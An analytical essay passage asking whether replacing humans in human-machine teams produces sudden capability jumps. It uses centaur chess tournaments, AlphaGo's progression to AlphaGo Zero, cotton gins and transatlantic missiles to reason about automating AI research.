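Their advantage wasn't overwhelming. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from those tournaments and about as many by engines of the same period. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

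In 2014 Nickel ran another freestyle tournament with much stronger engines. After 18 of its 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 in the 96 games between them. That 56% score corresponds to an advantage of about 40 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. With so few games, the true advantage could have been from zero to about 80 points. The teams also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games, and won only four times with Black.

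By 2017 the teams' lead over engines had disappeared or become too small to measure. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion among the players, Ozymandias rated the best engine at 2600 and the best team at 2589 after 20 rounds, leaving out players with only a game or two. Ozymandias had corrected some of the results by hand, and the leaders drew about nine in ten of their games. After the tournament, in *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought teams played better but called the difference negligible.

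People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a move that both people and engines had overlooked. Such chances almost vanished after engines began to use neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses.

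The tournament records show human-computer teams, known as centaurs, ahead from 2005 to 2014 and with no clear lead by 2017. The writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), says the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. The human on a team used to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed, but Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now does this.

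### Why chess strength didn't jump

The best chess in the world barely changed when engines caught up with human-engine teams. A team that dropped its human member in 2014 would probably have lost about 40 Elo points. In 2017, it would have gained about 11, by Ozymandias' figures, so at some point in between, dropping the human would have made no difference. AI Impacts also found no jump in the ratings of engines playing alone between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

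*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reproduced this pattern with simulated teams. It paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned entirely from games against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a third program chose which move to play. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%, but together they scored 54% with the best practical chooser, about 100 Elo points better than Maia alone.

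The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions. The team's advantage shrank and soon disappeared. Even when Leela was far stronger, an idealised chooser that could simulate the rest of the game still found moves where Maia's suggestions helped, but no practical chooser could identify them.

In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a team of a person and an AI can outperform both of its members only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more their knowledge overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the team is best. At the top of that range, the team is no better than the AI alone, so switching to the AI alone at exactly that point would produce no jump.

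Chess is good evidence for Christiano's claim that people hand over work when the two methods are about equal. But that evidence is about quality, and much of the case for a jump in AI research is about speed. A freestyle game could easily last three hours. In that time, an engine could play about 2,000 five-second games against itself, though not as well. If anyone had measured chess in games per day, removing the people would have produced an enormous jump, even though playing strength hardly changed.

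After mapping 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* that people playing better with a machine's help doesn't show that the team is better than the machine alone. Productivity surveys at AI companies compare researchers with and without AI, so they also can't show whether the AI would do better or worse without the researchers.

### Go without human games

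AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, began by studying human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only from its own games. DeepMind published both programs' ratings in *Nature* in 2017, on a scale that can't be compared with chess ratings.

| Version | Known for | Human games in training | Elo rating |
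|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Winning 60 online games against professionals, by January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Publication in October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Most of the gain in strength from Lee to Zero came from something other than removing the human contribution. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as Zero but started from human games, and it achieved 77% of the total gain (1,119 Elo points).

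DeepMind's tests of the network design support the same conclusion. Using a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Removing the human games accounts for at most the last 327 points, from Master to Zero, because Zero also dropped some hand-designed inputs and no longer judged positions by quickly playing them out to the end. Going by the dates in the table, AlphaGo improved by more than 100 points a month while it still used human games, and by less than 40 a month between Master and Zero.

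DeepMind did find that imitation has limits. It trained one network only to copy human moves and an identical one through self-play. The first network was initially better, but the self-play network overtook it within a day. This doesn't contradict the comparison with Master, because Master started from human games and then went beyond them.

AlphaGo Zero is also a poor example of people leaving a process, because people had never taken part in the self-play. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. If a person had needed one minute to approve each game, the approvals would have taken about 40 years of full-time work, and removing that person would have produced an enormous jump.

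### Cotton and missiles

Cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from raw cotton, is one of the best-known cases of a machine replacing manual labour. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Two lesser-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but the records are poor and may be missing the steps in between.

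The effect on the industry was smoother. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path after it, and people kept using other methods for at least 60 years. The gin only partly automated the work, since someone still had to feed it. Output per person would be a misleading measure of the step to full automation, because it becomes infinite when the last worker leaves, even if the factory produces no more cotton than the day before.

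AI Impacts has much better data on carrying weapons across the Atlantic, a task that did go from partly to wholly automatic. Until 1957, the fastest way to do it was by crewed aircraft, and the record was 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, had no crew and flew at about 10,000 knots, a 35-fold increase in one step.

But the missile was fast because it had a new kind of engine, not because it had no crew. In 1961 a rocket developed from the R-7 carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit at an even higher speed. The new engine arrived at the same time as the crew was removed. A similar coincidence could happen in AI research if the model that finally replaces the researchers is also much better than its predecessor at everything else.

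### The uneven-skills argument

A machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job. Since it will improve at some parts faster than others, it will probably be far better than the person at some of them by the time it is good enough at all of them. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when they replace human drivers.

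The Atlantic crossings show how this can happen. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft didn't have the range until 1919, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed showed up in the crossing record all at once.

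Missiles had to make an even larger jump. They fly unpowered for most of the way, so they must reach about 7,000 knots early in the flight to coast across the ocean. As Grace points out, someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Each improvement in range brought missiles closer to crossing the ocean, and the first to cross would break the speed record by a wide margin.

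AI Impacts has two replies to the uneven-skills argument. First, machines replace people and older machines all the time, so large jumps would be common if uneven skills often caused them, but they are rare. Second, people can usually use a machine for what it does well before it replaces them. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation.

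The second reply fails for some skills, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A computer that reacts in a millisecond but can't drive safely can't give its reaction speed to a human driver. The same applies to an AI that could run 100 research projects a day if it didn't need a person to choose each one.

AI research is less all-or-nothing than crossing an ocean, because an AI that can do half of a research project already speeds it up, while an aircraft with half the necessary range was no use to a passenger. The transatlantic flight is therefore a good comparison for whatever judgement AI masters last, but not for the coding and experiments it already does.

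### None of these machines built its successor

One reader of Gwern's comments objected that games like chess, in which players can see everything and have few options, are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that the people who had promoted human-machine teams as the future of work had drawn their lesson from the same games. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. Chess has another limitation as a guide. As play approaches perfection, nearly every game ends in a draw, so we can no longer tell from the results whether a person adds anything.

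A more serious difference is that these machines didn't improve the process that made them. People made the improvements to Stockfish and the cotton gin. AlphaGo Zero came closest, since each version of its network played the games that trained the next. But it couldn't change its own design or learning method, and its progress slowed as training went on. These cases can test whether removing people causes a leap, but not how much AI progress would accelerate once AI improved itself.

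Self-improvement could also shorten the period in which people and machines are about equal. In chess that period lasted several years, so players had time to notice and adapt, and a team that kept its human member a year too long lost very little. Machines improved much faster in Go. A team that had stayed at AlphaGo Lee's strength would have won about one game in 600 against AlphaGo Master ten months later. An AI company that took that long to notice that its researchers had become a hindrance could see a large jump when it removed them.
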